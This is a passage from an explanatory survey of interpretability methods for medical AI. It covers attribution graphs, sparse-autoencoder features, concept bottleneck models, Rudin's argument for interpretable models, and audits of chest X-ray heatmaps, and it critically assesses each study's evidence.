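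Graphs of real models need pruning because even a short text can produce millions of arrows. The program estimates each node's influence on the output along all paths and removes the weakest nodes and arrows. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers merge features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

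### Anthropic's graphs of a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, using 30 million features. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

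In another example, the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about when making a diagnosis. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and others for gallbladder disease. The pre-eclampsia features led to the model's two most likely answers, visual disturbances and protein in the urine. After the researchers suppressed these features, the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

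The researchers selected these successful examples. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for drawing such graphs of models whose weights anyone can download. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

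### What the graph is faithful to

An attribution graph directly describes the local replacement model. Whether it also describes the original network depends partly on how much the transcoders fail to capture. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy ones. Still, a graph made of features alone would describe a model that often gives a different answer from the original.

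Error nodes restore the output for one input but do not guarantee that the two models compute it in the same way. In the small graph, the outputs match exactly, but the predicted effect of removing the marker is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two models agree after a change. In their tests, the effects of changes were mostly consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

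A feature's name may be less reliable than its arrows. The arrows come from gradients, which measure the effect of a small intervention, but researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a language model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a statistical test ranked first barely changed the probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but they also prove that observed activations don't show how a network would respond to a change in a direction in which the activations never varied. Two networks could therefore match on every observed input and respond differently to the same intervention.

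The best way to check a graph is to intervene on the original network, but some interventions will match the graph even if it is wrong. One way to switch off a feature is to subtract its pattern from the original network's activations. In the example network, subtracting the marker feature's 2/3 from the output gives 1/3, as the graph implies, regardless of how the network uses the marker. Removing the marker from the scan and rerunning the network gives 1, which shows that the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their technique, which holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. Even if a graph passes, other graphs may pass the same checks.

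### Graphs of models that process images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, an open model that answers questions about images. A vision encoder splits the image into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens. A 34-layer language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question. Yang and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer of the language model.

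| Step | Setting or cost |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | About 60 hours on eight H100 processors |
| Maximum number of features considered | 7,500 |
| Share of influence kept in pruning | 0.8 for nodes, 0.98 for arrows |
| Computing the graph for a simple question about an image | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Finding inputs that activate about 1,000 features | 20 hours on one H100 |

After pruning, a graph usually had fewer than 2,000 features. Collecting the examples needed to name these features took far longer than drawing the graph, and people then had to name and group them by hand. A hospital could do this for a few puzzling errors but hardly for every scan.

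Features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20. A picture of Mars also activated features for a space shuttle, though the picture contained none. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the model's answer changed to match.

They describe such circuits as genuine causal mechanisms, but they ran these interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results by inspection. The experiments therefore show that the graphs describe this replacement model, but not how well they describe Gemma. The graphs also start from the image tokens, so they leave out the vision encoder's processing. The researchers used attention rollout to find which part of the image a token represented, and they report that the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. In a medical model,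 a graph like this could show that an image token contributed to "pneumonia" without reliably showing where on the X-ray the evidence was.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) presents graphs for FLUX.1, which generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains a single feature at one layer, position and step, and takes about 40 minutes to produce on an H100. The researchers kept every error node when pruning, so a reader can see how much is missing. For features in the image-processing part of the network, other features accounted for 46% of the total, error nodes for 30% and the raw inputs for 12%. Pruning and other cut-offs removed the rest. For features in the text part, other features accounted for 84%. These figures come from one image generator, but they show that a method can work much better on text than on images.

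Their interventions were more convincing than Yang and colleagues' because they replaced only the MLPs that contained the chosen features, left the rest of the model unchanged, and had people label the images without knowing which were which. In one test, they tried to make the model draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. They always suppressed the feature for red and three others, which they chose in different ways. With features chosen from the graph, 82.1% of images had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% for features that tended to be active at the same time as the red one. This difference was not statistically significant, so the 82.1% is much weaker evidence for the graph than it would seem on its own. However, the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

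### Automatic labelling

ADAG is meant to automate the grouping and naming of units. For each unit, the program calculates which input words contributed to its activation and which possible outputs it supports. It groups units with similar profiles, and a language model writes several descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's profile from each description, and the program keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual profile.

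Arora and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with human ones for eight groups of units involved in the question about Dallas. For the inputs that activated a group, the average correlation was 0.77 for the automatic descriptions and 0.78 for the human ones. For the outputs that a group supported, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65 respectively. The automatic descriptions had an advantage, because the program generated several and kept the best. The comparison also measures whether a language model can use a description to predict numbers, so a doctor might still find the human wording clearer.

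The groups were not sharply separated. The silhouette score was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. These scores are no better than those for Kori and colleagues' clusters, although the data are very different. Arora and colleagues also had to choose the number of groups by hand.

### Sparse features of medical images

The medical studies so far use parts of this method, but none of those described here draws a full attribution graph from a scan to a diagnosis.

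In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) studied BiomedParse, an image model that specialises in medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' summaries of 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, holding back the scans from three institutions for testing. They then tested how well a few of the autoencoders' features could replace the full summary in recognising anatomy. With 10 features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its performance and DINOv3 kept 82.4%.

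The percentages are shares of the AUC. BiomedParse's full summary had an AUC of 0.907, so 87.8% of that is about 0.80. Random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would score 55%. The ten features kept about 73% of the full summary's improvement over chance, which is still a lot for so few numbers.

Wesp and colleagues included a copy of BiomedParse with random weights as a control. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variation in its summaries, close to the 94.1% for the trained model, but the AUC from the random model's features was only 0.61 to 0.65. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the features are meaningful.

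To name the features, the researchers had a medical language model describe the images that activated each one most strongly. They then had a second copy of the model pick the right description from five. It succeeded for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, where guessing would give 20. Each set of 100 contained the features that scored best for responding to consistent anatomy, and no doctor checked the names. The dataset also excludes scans showing disease, so the study cannot show whether tumours or haemorrhages would get clear features of their own.

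Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) came closer to explaining a diagnosis with *CXR-LanIC*. They trained 100 transcoders on a chest X-ray classifier and selected about 5,000 patterns from 1.5 million candidates. A simple linear model then predicts each of five findings from 20 to 50 patterns. But this linear model is a new classifier, so its weights do not explain the original one. The transcoders received text from the radiologist's report along with the image, so a pattern may reflect what the radiologist wrote. The team planned to name the patterns and ask radiologists to check them, but had not yet done so.

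### Steering a model that writes radiology reports

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, examined MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports from chest X-rays. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on one of its middle layers. GPT-4o, a general language model, described each feature from examples of text that did or did not activate it, without seeing the X-rays. To score a description, a language model used it to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of active examples that the model found.

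Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which is about the score expected from guessing. The highest-scoring descriptions included those of chest tubes, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the use of the word "however". Some of the low scores may be due to the labelling method, since a feature for a visual pattern that reports rarely mention would be hard to describe from text.

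Bouzid and colleagues then intervened on the original model, MAIRA-2. While it wrote reports for 7,906 X-ray studies, they added the pattern of a well-described feature to its activations, and a language model judged which changes matched the feature's description. For the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and no other. About 35% of reports did not change, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. In one report, strengthening a feature described as telephone notification of findings added mentions of a collapsed lung and fluid on the left side.

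Changing the features affected the reports, but often not in the way the features' names implied. This mismatch could also have other causes, including the size of the intervention and a model's inability to add a finding that the report already contains. Even so, a name that accurately predicts when a feature is active is not enough to predict what changing the feature will do.

### A feature behind inconsistent answers

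A medical model may answer "no" when a doctor asks whether there is a pneumothorax but "yes" when asked about a collapsed lung, although the two terms mean the same thing. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) looked for the cause of such flips in MedGemma 4B, Google's open medical model. They collected 158 clear cases and used an existing sparse autoencoder to compare the features at layer 17 for each pair of questions.

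The activation of feature 3818 often changed sharply with the wording of the question. It was about 280 to 390 for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for casual ones such as "Can you see X?". The feature did not simply detect the word "evidence", since its activation was only 68 for "Any evidence of X here?". Answers were more cautious when its activation was high.

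Sadanandan and Behzadan removed only the feature's change from the original model's activations. On average, this recovered 44.8% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and it completely reversed 23 of the 158 flips (15%), so the feature is a partial cause. Four other features also reduced flips when suppressed.

Holding the feature at zero for 4,407 questions lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, a relative reduction of 31%, while suppressing a random feature had no effect. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. The answers also depended slightly more on the image, so the model had not become more consistent by ignoring it. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%.

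Rewriting every question in one standard form is much simpler and worked almost as well. It reduced flips to 12.4% with a smaller loss of accuracy, and the two methods together reduced them to 9.2%. The analysis still helps identify part of the cause, but a hospital that only wants consistent answers could start by standardizing the questions.

### CRAFT and attention heads

Transcoder graphs treat attention as fixed, so they can't explain errors that arise from where a model attends. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention itself. A head is the part of a transformer layer that produces and uses one table of attention weights. Zhu and colleagues looked for heads responsible for two kinds of error in models that answer medical questions about images. In one, a misleading sentence overrides a correct reading of the image. In the other, the model gives a definite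 answer although the important part of the image is hidden.

They ran each case with and without a misleading sentence, then copied one layer's activations from the clean run into the misled run and measured how much the preference for the wrong answer shrank. Within the layers that mattered most, they switched off single heads and selected those for which this reduced the error without harming accuracy on ordinary questions. The final sets had only six heads in Hulu-Med 4B and ten in InternVL3.5 4B.

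The table gives the share of cases in which a model followed the misleading text on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. The control switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model and position of the text | Unchanged | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B, just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
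| Hulu-Med 14B, before the question | 10.6% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, just before the answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |

The selected heads matter more than random ones. Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of Hulu-Med 4B. After they switched off the heads, the classifiers could still detect that the text conflicted with the image, but were much worse at predicting whether the model would follow the text. This suggests that the heads affect how the model resolves the conflict more than whether it registers one.

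The heads behind overconfident answers were in later layers. The researchers hid the relevant part of the image, so that the correct response was "unknown". On the SLAKE dataset, switching off the selected heads raised the share of "unknown" responses from Hulu-Med 4B from 37.9% to 65.2%, compared with 45.5% when random heads were switched off. On HealMed-VQA, the share rose from 78.4% to 98.2%, but switching off random heads also raised it to 86.8%. More than two fifths of the gain on HealMed-VQA may therefore come from disrupting the model in general rather than from switching off the selected heads.

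Switching off the selected heads had side effects. When SLAKE prompts began with misleading text, it turned 5.1% of Hulu-Med 4B's answers from correct to wrong, compared with 3.0% for random heads.

CRAFT provides stronger causal evidence than a graph whose interventions stay inside a replacement model, but it describes much less, because it identifies heads that contribute to an error but not the information they carry or the steps between them. The set of heads is also incomplete. When the misleading sentence came just before the answer, Hulu-Med 4B still followed it in 70.3% of cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the text then reaches the answer by a shorter route that bypasses the selected heads.

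## Networks built to decide through named concepts

The graphs and circuits described so far come from searching a finished network for concepts. Developers can instead choose the concepts first and build a network that has to use them. Each diagnosis then comes with a list of findings that a doctor can check against the scan and correct.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an image x into one number per concept. The second part, f, calculates the output from those numbers alone, so the whole network is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer so it has one unit per concept, and add a loss term that trains each unit to match its concept. Training therefore needs images that experts have labeled with both the concepts and the diagnosis.

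Suppose a network grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using two concepts, each scored from 0 to 2, and its second part has learned this rule:

grade = joint narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, the first part gives 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, so the grade is 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are an artefact and changes the spur score to 0. The program reruns the second part, and the grade falls to 1.

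The radiologist has intervened on the network, not on the knee. Koh and colleagues imagine a network that uses swelling to grade arthritis, although swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could make the grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways of training g, which predicts the concepts from an image, and f, which predicts the output from the concepts. Independent training trains f on the experts' concept values, while sequential training trains it on the predictions of a finished g. Joint training trains both at once by minimising the loss for the output plus λ times the loss for the concepts. The comparison used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten concepts and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

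| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

A program imitated a clinician by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A real clinician might reduce it less, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, and the program always supplied the recorded value. Koh and colleagues say that more careful studies with people are needed to show a benefit for radiologists.

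Joint training on the knee X-rays with λ at 0.01 gave the concepts so little weight that correcting them to their true values slightly increased the error. Independent training gave the best grades once all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly worse ones without any corrections. Accurate grades don't guarantee that corrections will help, so a developer who wants doctors to correct the network has to test corrections directly.

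Concepts may be hard to recover from a network that was not trained on them. When Koh and colleagues used linear models to predict the concepts from the standard knee network's activations, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck networks.

### Causal Concept Graph Models

In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the other concepts unchanged. But a mass can block an airway and make the lung behind it collapse, so a radiologist who corrects "mass" may also want the network to reconsider "blocked airway" and "collapsed lung". In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts and the final answer in a graph so that correcting one concept can change others.

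The network first turns the image into a set of hidden numbers for each variable (each concept and the final answer). It makes a first estimate of every variable from these numbers, then recalculates each variable from its own hidden numbers and the first estimates of the others. A table of learned weights determines which variables can affect which. Training removes weights below a threshold and penalises loops, so that the remaining weights form a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Training also feeds in the true labels in place of the first estimates, which prepares the network for corrections. Once trained, the network follows the arrows through the graph.

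Dominici and colleagues tested the method on artificial data (Checkmark), simple shapes (dSprites), faces (CelebA) and small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), but not on medical data. The table gives the average accuracy over all variables.

| Network | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 90.15% | 99.53% | 79.55% | 94.85% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.34% | 99.55% | 79.00% | 92.17% |
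| Causal Concept Graph Model | 88.24% | 99.44% | 78.23% | 93.32% |

The graph lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points compared with the standard network, but it made corrections more effective. On CelebA, seven corrections raised accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 points, a gain that the bottleneck models reached only after every concept was corrected. For concepts alone, the paper reports gains of up to about 25 points, but its plot for CelebA ends near 10, so the larger figure may come from another dataset.

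Dominici and colleagues also tested whether they could stop one variable from affecting another by fixing every variable on the paths between them. The remaining effect was exactly zero in their model and about 98% to 100% of the original in ordinary bottlenecks. This difference follows largely from the designs, because fixing those variables blocks every path in their model's graph, while a concept in an ordinary bottleneck affects the answer directly.

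Each variable also receives its own hidden numbers from the image, so a diagnosis could depend on something that no arrow in the graph shows. In one CelebA example, the model predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive", but in another, switching on "wearing lipstick" also switches on "attractive". A single graph without loops cannot contain both effects, so the examples may come from different trained models.

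As with any decision diagram, a graph can correctly show how a model decides and still be medically wrong. Dominici and colleagues describe a model that predicts smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. It might predict well even though smoking causes lung cancer, not the reverse. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model causally transparent if a user can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and causally reliable if that structure also matches the world.

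### CCW-Net

A network can recognise its concepts accurately and still base its answer on the wrong ones. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree and colleagues (November 2026) give the example of a bird classifier that reports "has red plumage" for every cardinal, although its answer comes from "has crest". Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, uses mediation analysis during training to make the answer depend on the concepts that are present.

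CCW-Net builds on an existing network whose weights stay fixed. It turns the activations of that network's last hidden layer into one vector, a list of numbers, for each concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction shows how the concept appears in this case. An attention layer, h, calculates the output Ŷ from the vectors. The training losses use three differences:

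- Δ⁰ = Ŷ − h(0) is the effect of switching on all the concept vectors together, starting from zero.
- Δ⁰ⱼ = h(concept j alone) − h(0) is the effect of switching on only concept j.
- Δᶜᶠⱼ = h(concept j replaced) − Ŷ is the effect of replacing concept j's vector with one for the opposite label, which a separate model generates.

If Y is the correct output, the losses for one training example are:

| Loss | Requirement | Formula |
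|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Switching on an absent concept should not change the output | Σ ‖Δᶜᶠⱼ‖² over absent concepts |
| Sufficiency | The separate effects of the present concepts should add up to the correct output | ‖h(0) + Σ Δ⁰ⱼ − Y‖², summing over present concepts |
| Independence | The separate effects of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect | ‖Δ⁰ − Σ Δ⁰ⱼ‖², summing over all concepts |

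An optional fourth loss stops a few of the present concepts from carrying the whole effect.

In the example network, for a patient with a lesion and a marker, each finding alone raises the output by 1, but both together also raise it by only 1. The independence loss is (1 − 2)² = 1, so training would push the network away from the rule "lesion or marker".

The necessity loss could cause more trouble in medicine, where a healthy patient may have no findings at all. It requires the output to stay the same when a lesion is added to this patient, while the sufficiency loss requires a lesion alone to produce "disease". If each concept is just 0 or 1, no network can satisfy both. Longer vectors can reduce the conflict, because the lesion vector generated for a healthy patient can differ from a sick patient's. The aircraft and driving tasks avoid the conflict because at least one concept is always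 present.

Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on flying a simulated aircraft behind another, driving a simulated car and identifying birds, but not on medical data. The table shows how much of the concepts' measured effect on the output came from concepts that were present.

| Task | CCW-Net with the causal losses | CCW-Net without them | Earlier concept network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
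| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Birds | Not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The earlier network was a concept bottleneck for the bird task and a related design, CW-Net, for the other tasks. On aircraft control, CW-Net recognised its two pairs of concepts with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy. Yet the two concepts present, out of four, accounted for only half of the effect, the same share as if it were spread evenly across all four. Recognising concepts accurately therefore does not show that the output depends on the right ones.

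Most of the improvement came from CCW-Net's architecture rather than its causal losses. On the driving task, the losses made a difference well within the uncertainty. CCW-Net's driving error was also much higher than CW-Net's (0.0419 against 0.0015), although both completed the task. The bird comparison favours CCW-Net because the test sets each concept to "absent" in turn, and CCW-Net's training has already pushed the vectors of absent concepts towards zero.

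### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case for interpretable models over post hoc explanations has five main premises:

1. A post hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons. If race correlates with age and criminal record, a rule based on race may mimic a model that uses only age and record.
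3. Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.
4. An opaque score is hard to combine with facts outside the data, and complicated procedures invite human error.
5. An interpretable model can often be just as accurate.

The first premise is convincing for the example network, since a hospital could use the rule "lesion or marker" instead of the network. But it does not show that imperfect explanations are useless. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust them or the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether the method is faithful enough for a particular purpose, such as finding metal tags.

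The second and third premises are consistent with the heatmap tests described earlier. Part of the fourth applies less to scans. Rudin's example of human error is COMPAS, a criminal risk score with more than 130 factors, where a 1% rate of typing errors would put a mistake in over half of the forms. Radiologists don't enter scans by hand, but they may still not know whether a score already accounts for a patient's recent surgery.

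The argument depends most on the fifth premise, because a hospital might reasonably accept a worse explanation from an opaque model that detected more cancers. Rudin points out that three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. More generally, a limited dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set, and a large enough set probably includes one that people can understand. This is a reason to look for such a model, but does not guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

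### Does accuracy suffer?

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests the fifth premise in medical diagnosis. Its system, FlowXAI, diagnoses lymphoma from flow cytometry, which measures proteins on thousands of individual blood cells. FlowXAI learns explicit rules that group cells by whether particular markers are above or below a threshold. Several sets of rules contribute to the diagnosis, and the system rates the result as confident, probable or challenging according to how well the sets agree.

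On 19,493 blood samples, FlowXAI scored 81.8% for identifying the type of lymphoma, compared with 83% for an earlier neural network. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. FlowXAI's figure is an average over 100 ways of dividing the data, but the neural network's comes from only one, so the small difference is hard to interpret.

Thrun and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which FlowXAI scored 85.1% and the network 83%. FlowXAI's score covers only the 89% of samples it rated confident or probable, while the network's includes its difficult cases. The median score was 90% for confident diagnoses and 60% for challenging ones, so a doctor could use the ratings to decide which samples need closer attention.

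FlowXAI also needed far less training data than the neural network, 512 carefully chosen samples compared with 18,274. With this smaller set, it scored 87% on the 49% of test cases it rated confident but only 23% on the 21% it rated challenging, so the set did not work equally well for all cases. Thrun and colleagues also used data from a second laboratory, but they retrained the system there, so it is unclear how well it would work at a new laboratory without retraining.

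These results support Rudin's premise for data whose measurements already have names and meanings, where Rudin most expects it to hold. Images are harder because the network first has to find the concepts. This worked for the knee X-rays, where all three bottleneck networks had slightly smaller errors than the standard network.

Accuracy did suffer on the bird task, where the best bottleneck network misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the standard network 17.5%. Another interpretable design might close the gap, so the result does not refute the claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but it shows that developers cannot assume equal accuracy. Rudin's milder policy proposal would help here by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

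### Hidden information in the concepts

A bottleneck can fail to restrict the network if a concept's score also carries other information. Suppose "lesion" is the only concept, and the first part of a network gives a score of 0.9 for a lesion, 0.4 for a marker without a lesion, and 0.1 for neither. If scores above 0.5 count as "lesion present", the lesion label is correct for every patient. But the second part could learn to diagnose disease whenever the score is above 0.3. The network would then report "lesion absent" for a patient with only a marker, but still diagnose disease. If a doctor confirmed that there was no lesion by setting the score to 0, the diagnosis would disappear even though the stated finding had not changed.

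Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures it by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. The score was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for one that represents concepts as vectors. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that such vectors, which Causal Concept Graph Models use too, tend to amplify leakage. One design in *Measuring What Matters* scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that the concepts determine the diagnosis.

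*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values. If accuracy falls, the network was using information in the scores other than the concepts. By this standard, the knee network whose error rose after corrections probably had leakage.

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second part uses it. In the example, 0.4 and 0.1 would both become 0, and the marker could no longer affect the diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) states that binary values leak more than continuous ones. That seems to conflict with this mechanism, since rounding can only remove information from a score.

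Some researchers defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a network to use only its concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts extra information about the answer if the concept list is incomplete and developers control the information well, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. In medical use, the extra information may improve the diagnosis, but the doctor cannot see or correct it.

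### Labels, missing concepts and the first step

Labelling concepts takes experts' time, but Koh and colleagues argue that asking a doctor for a few more notes on a scan may be cheaper than recruiting another patient. Their sequential bottleneck, trained on about a quarter of the knee data, performed as well as a standard network trained on all of it. In Rountree and colleagues' experiments, labelling only 10% of the aircraft data lowered the share of the effect that came from present concepts only slightly, from 97.3% to 93.3%. Wrong labels did more damage, and the share fell to 71.6% when 10% of them were wrong. Concept accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

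A list of concepts can also omit something important. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a side channel that lets the image affect the answer directly. This could restore accuracy, but a doctor who corrected the "bone spur" concept could not be sure of removing its influence, because the side channel might have detected the same spur. Omitting a feature can help if the network would otherwise use it as a shortcut. In another experiment, each bird species had its own kind of background during training and a different one during testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck, whose concepts described the birds but not the backgrounds, misidentified 48.2%.

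The step from image to concept is still a deep network that nobody can interpret. If every training image with a bone spur also had a hospital marker, this network could use the marker to detect "bone spur", and the rest of the model would use the result as if it were a real finding. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that concept accuracy can still look high if the test data contain the same shortcut. CCW-Net does not solve this problem, because its causal claims cover only the step from concepts to output.

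Rudin describes a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of its training images. For a sparrow, it might match the head and throat to earlier examples, and it bases its answer on the weighted similarities. The matches are part of the computation, but the network also learns what counts as similar, so a reader may not know why it matched two patches.

A doctor can check a named finding without understanding how the network detected it. A radiologist who reads "bone spur present" can look for the spur on the X-ray, but a severity score alone gives them nothing so specific to check. This works best for findings that doctors can see themselves, and gives little protection if the network is useful mainly because it detects signs they would miss.

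## Whether heatmaps show what medical models rely on

When a network has no named concepts for a doctor to check, a heatmap is often the only explanation that comes with its diagnosis. Researchers have audited these maps by comparing the highlighted areas with areas that experts marked, and by changing the scans to find out which areas the networks used.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, with outlines around each collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The other had 14,863 images, with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The researchers trained two common convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, to detect the disease, and asked four questions about the maps:

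1. Does the map match the outline or box?
2. Does it change when random numbers replace the learned weights?
3. Do two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 give similar maps?
4. Do InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 give similar maps?

For the first question, they treated each pixel's importance as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the marked region. They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the map covers the region without highlighting much else, and 1 is perfect. They compared the heatmaps with the output of networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and with an "average mask", which is the average of the marked regions in all the training and validation images and so is the same for every patient.

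| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, located the disease better than the average mask, which contains no information about the patient. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but ranks whole regions instead of single pixels. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients matched the boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

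To pass the second test, a method's map from the random network had to be less similar to the original map than the maps of two different patients usually are to each other. XRAI failed on both collections. Its maps stayed too similar, perhaps because the outlines of its regions come from the image and not from the network. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both. Guided backpropagation's success is surprising, since its maps hardly changed in the 2018 randomisation test described earlier. One possible explanation is that chest X-rays of different patients look much alike, so their maps may be alike too, which would make this test easier to pass.

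The maps also differed between the two copies of InceptionV3. On the pneumothorax images, their similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, where 1 means identical. Two copies of the network trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. A hospital that retrained its network could therefore get quite different maps for the same patients. A low score does not prove that a map is wrong, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

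No method passed all the tests. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease when the location matters. They also note that their outlines exclude some useful evidence. For example, much of a chest tube may lie outside the outline, so a map that correctly showed a network's reliance on the tube would score lower.

Experts do not agree perfectly with each other either, so a heatmap could fall short of a perfect score and still be as good as a radiologist. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) therefore compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists, for ten kinds of finding and several network designs. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located the findings significantly less well than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those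 with complex shapes.

### Eyes, 3D scans and radiologists' gaze

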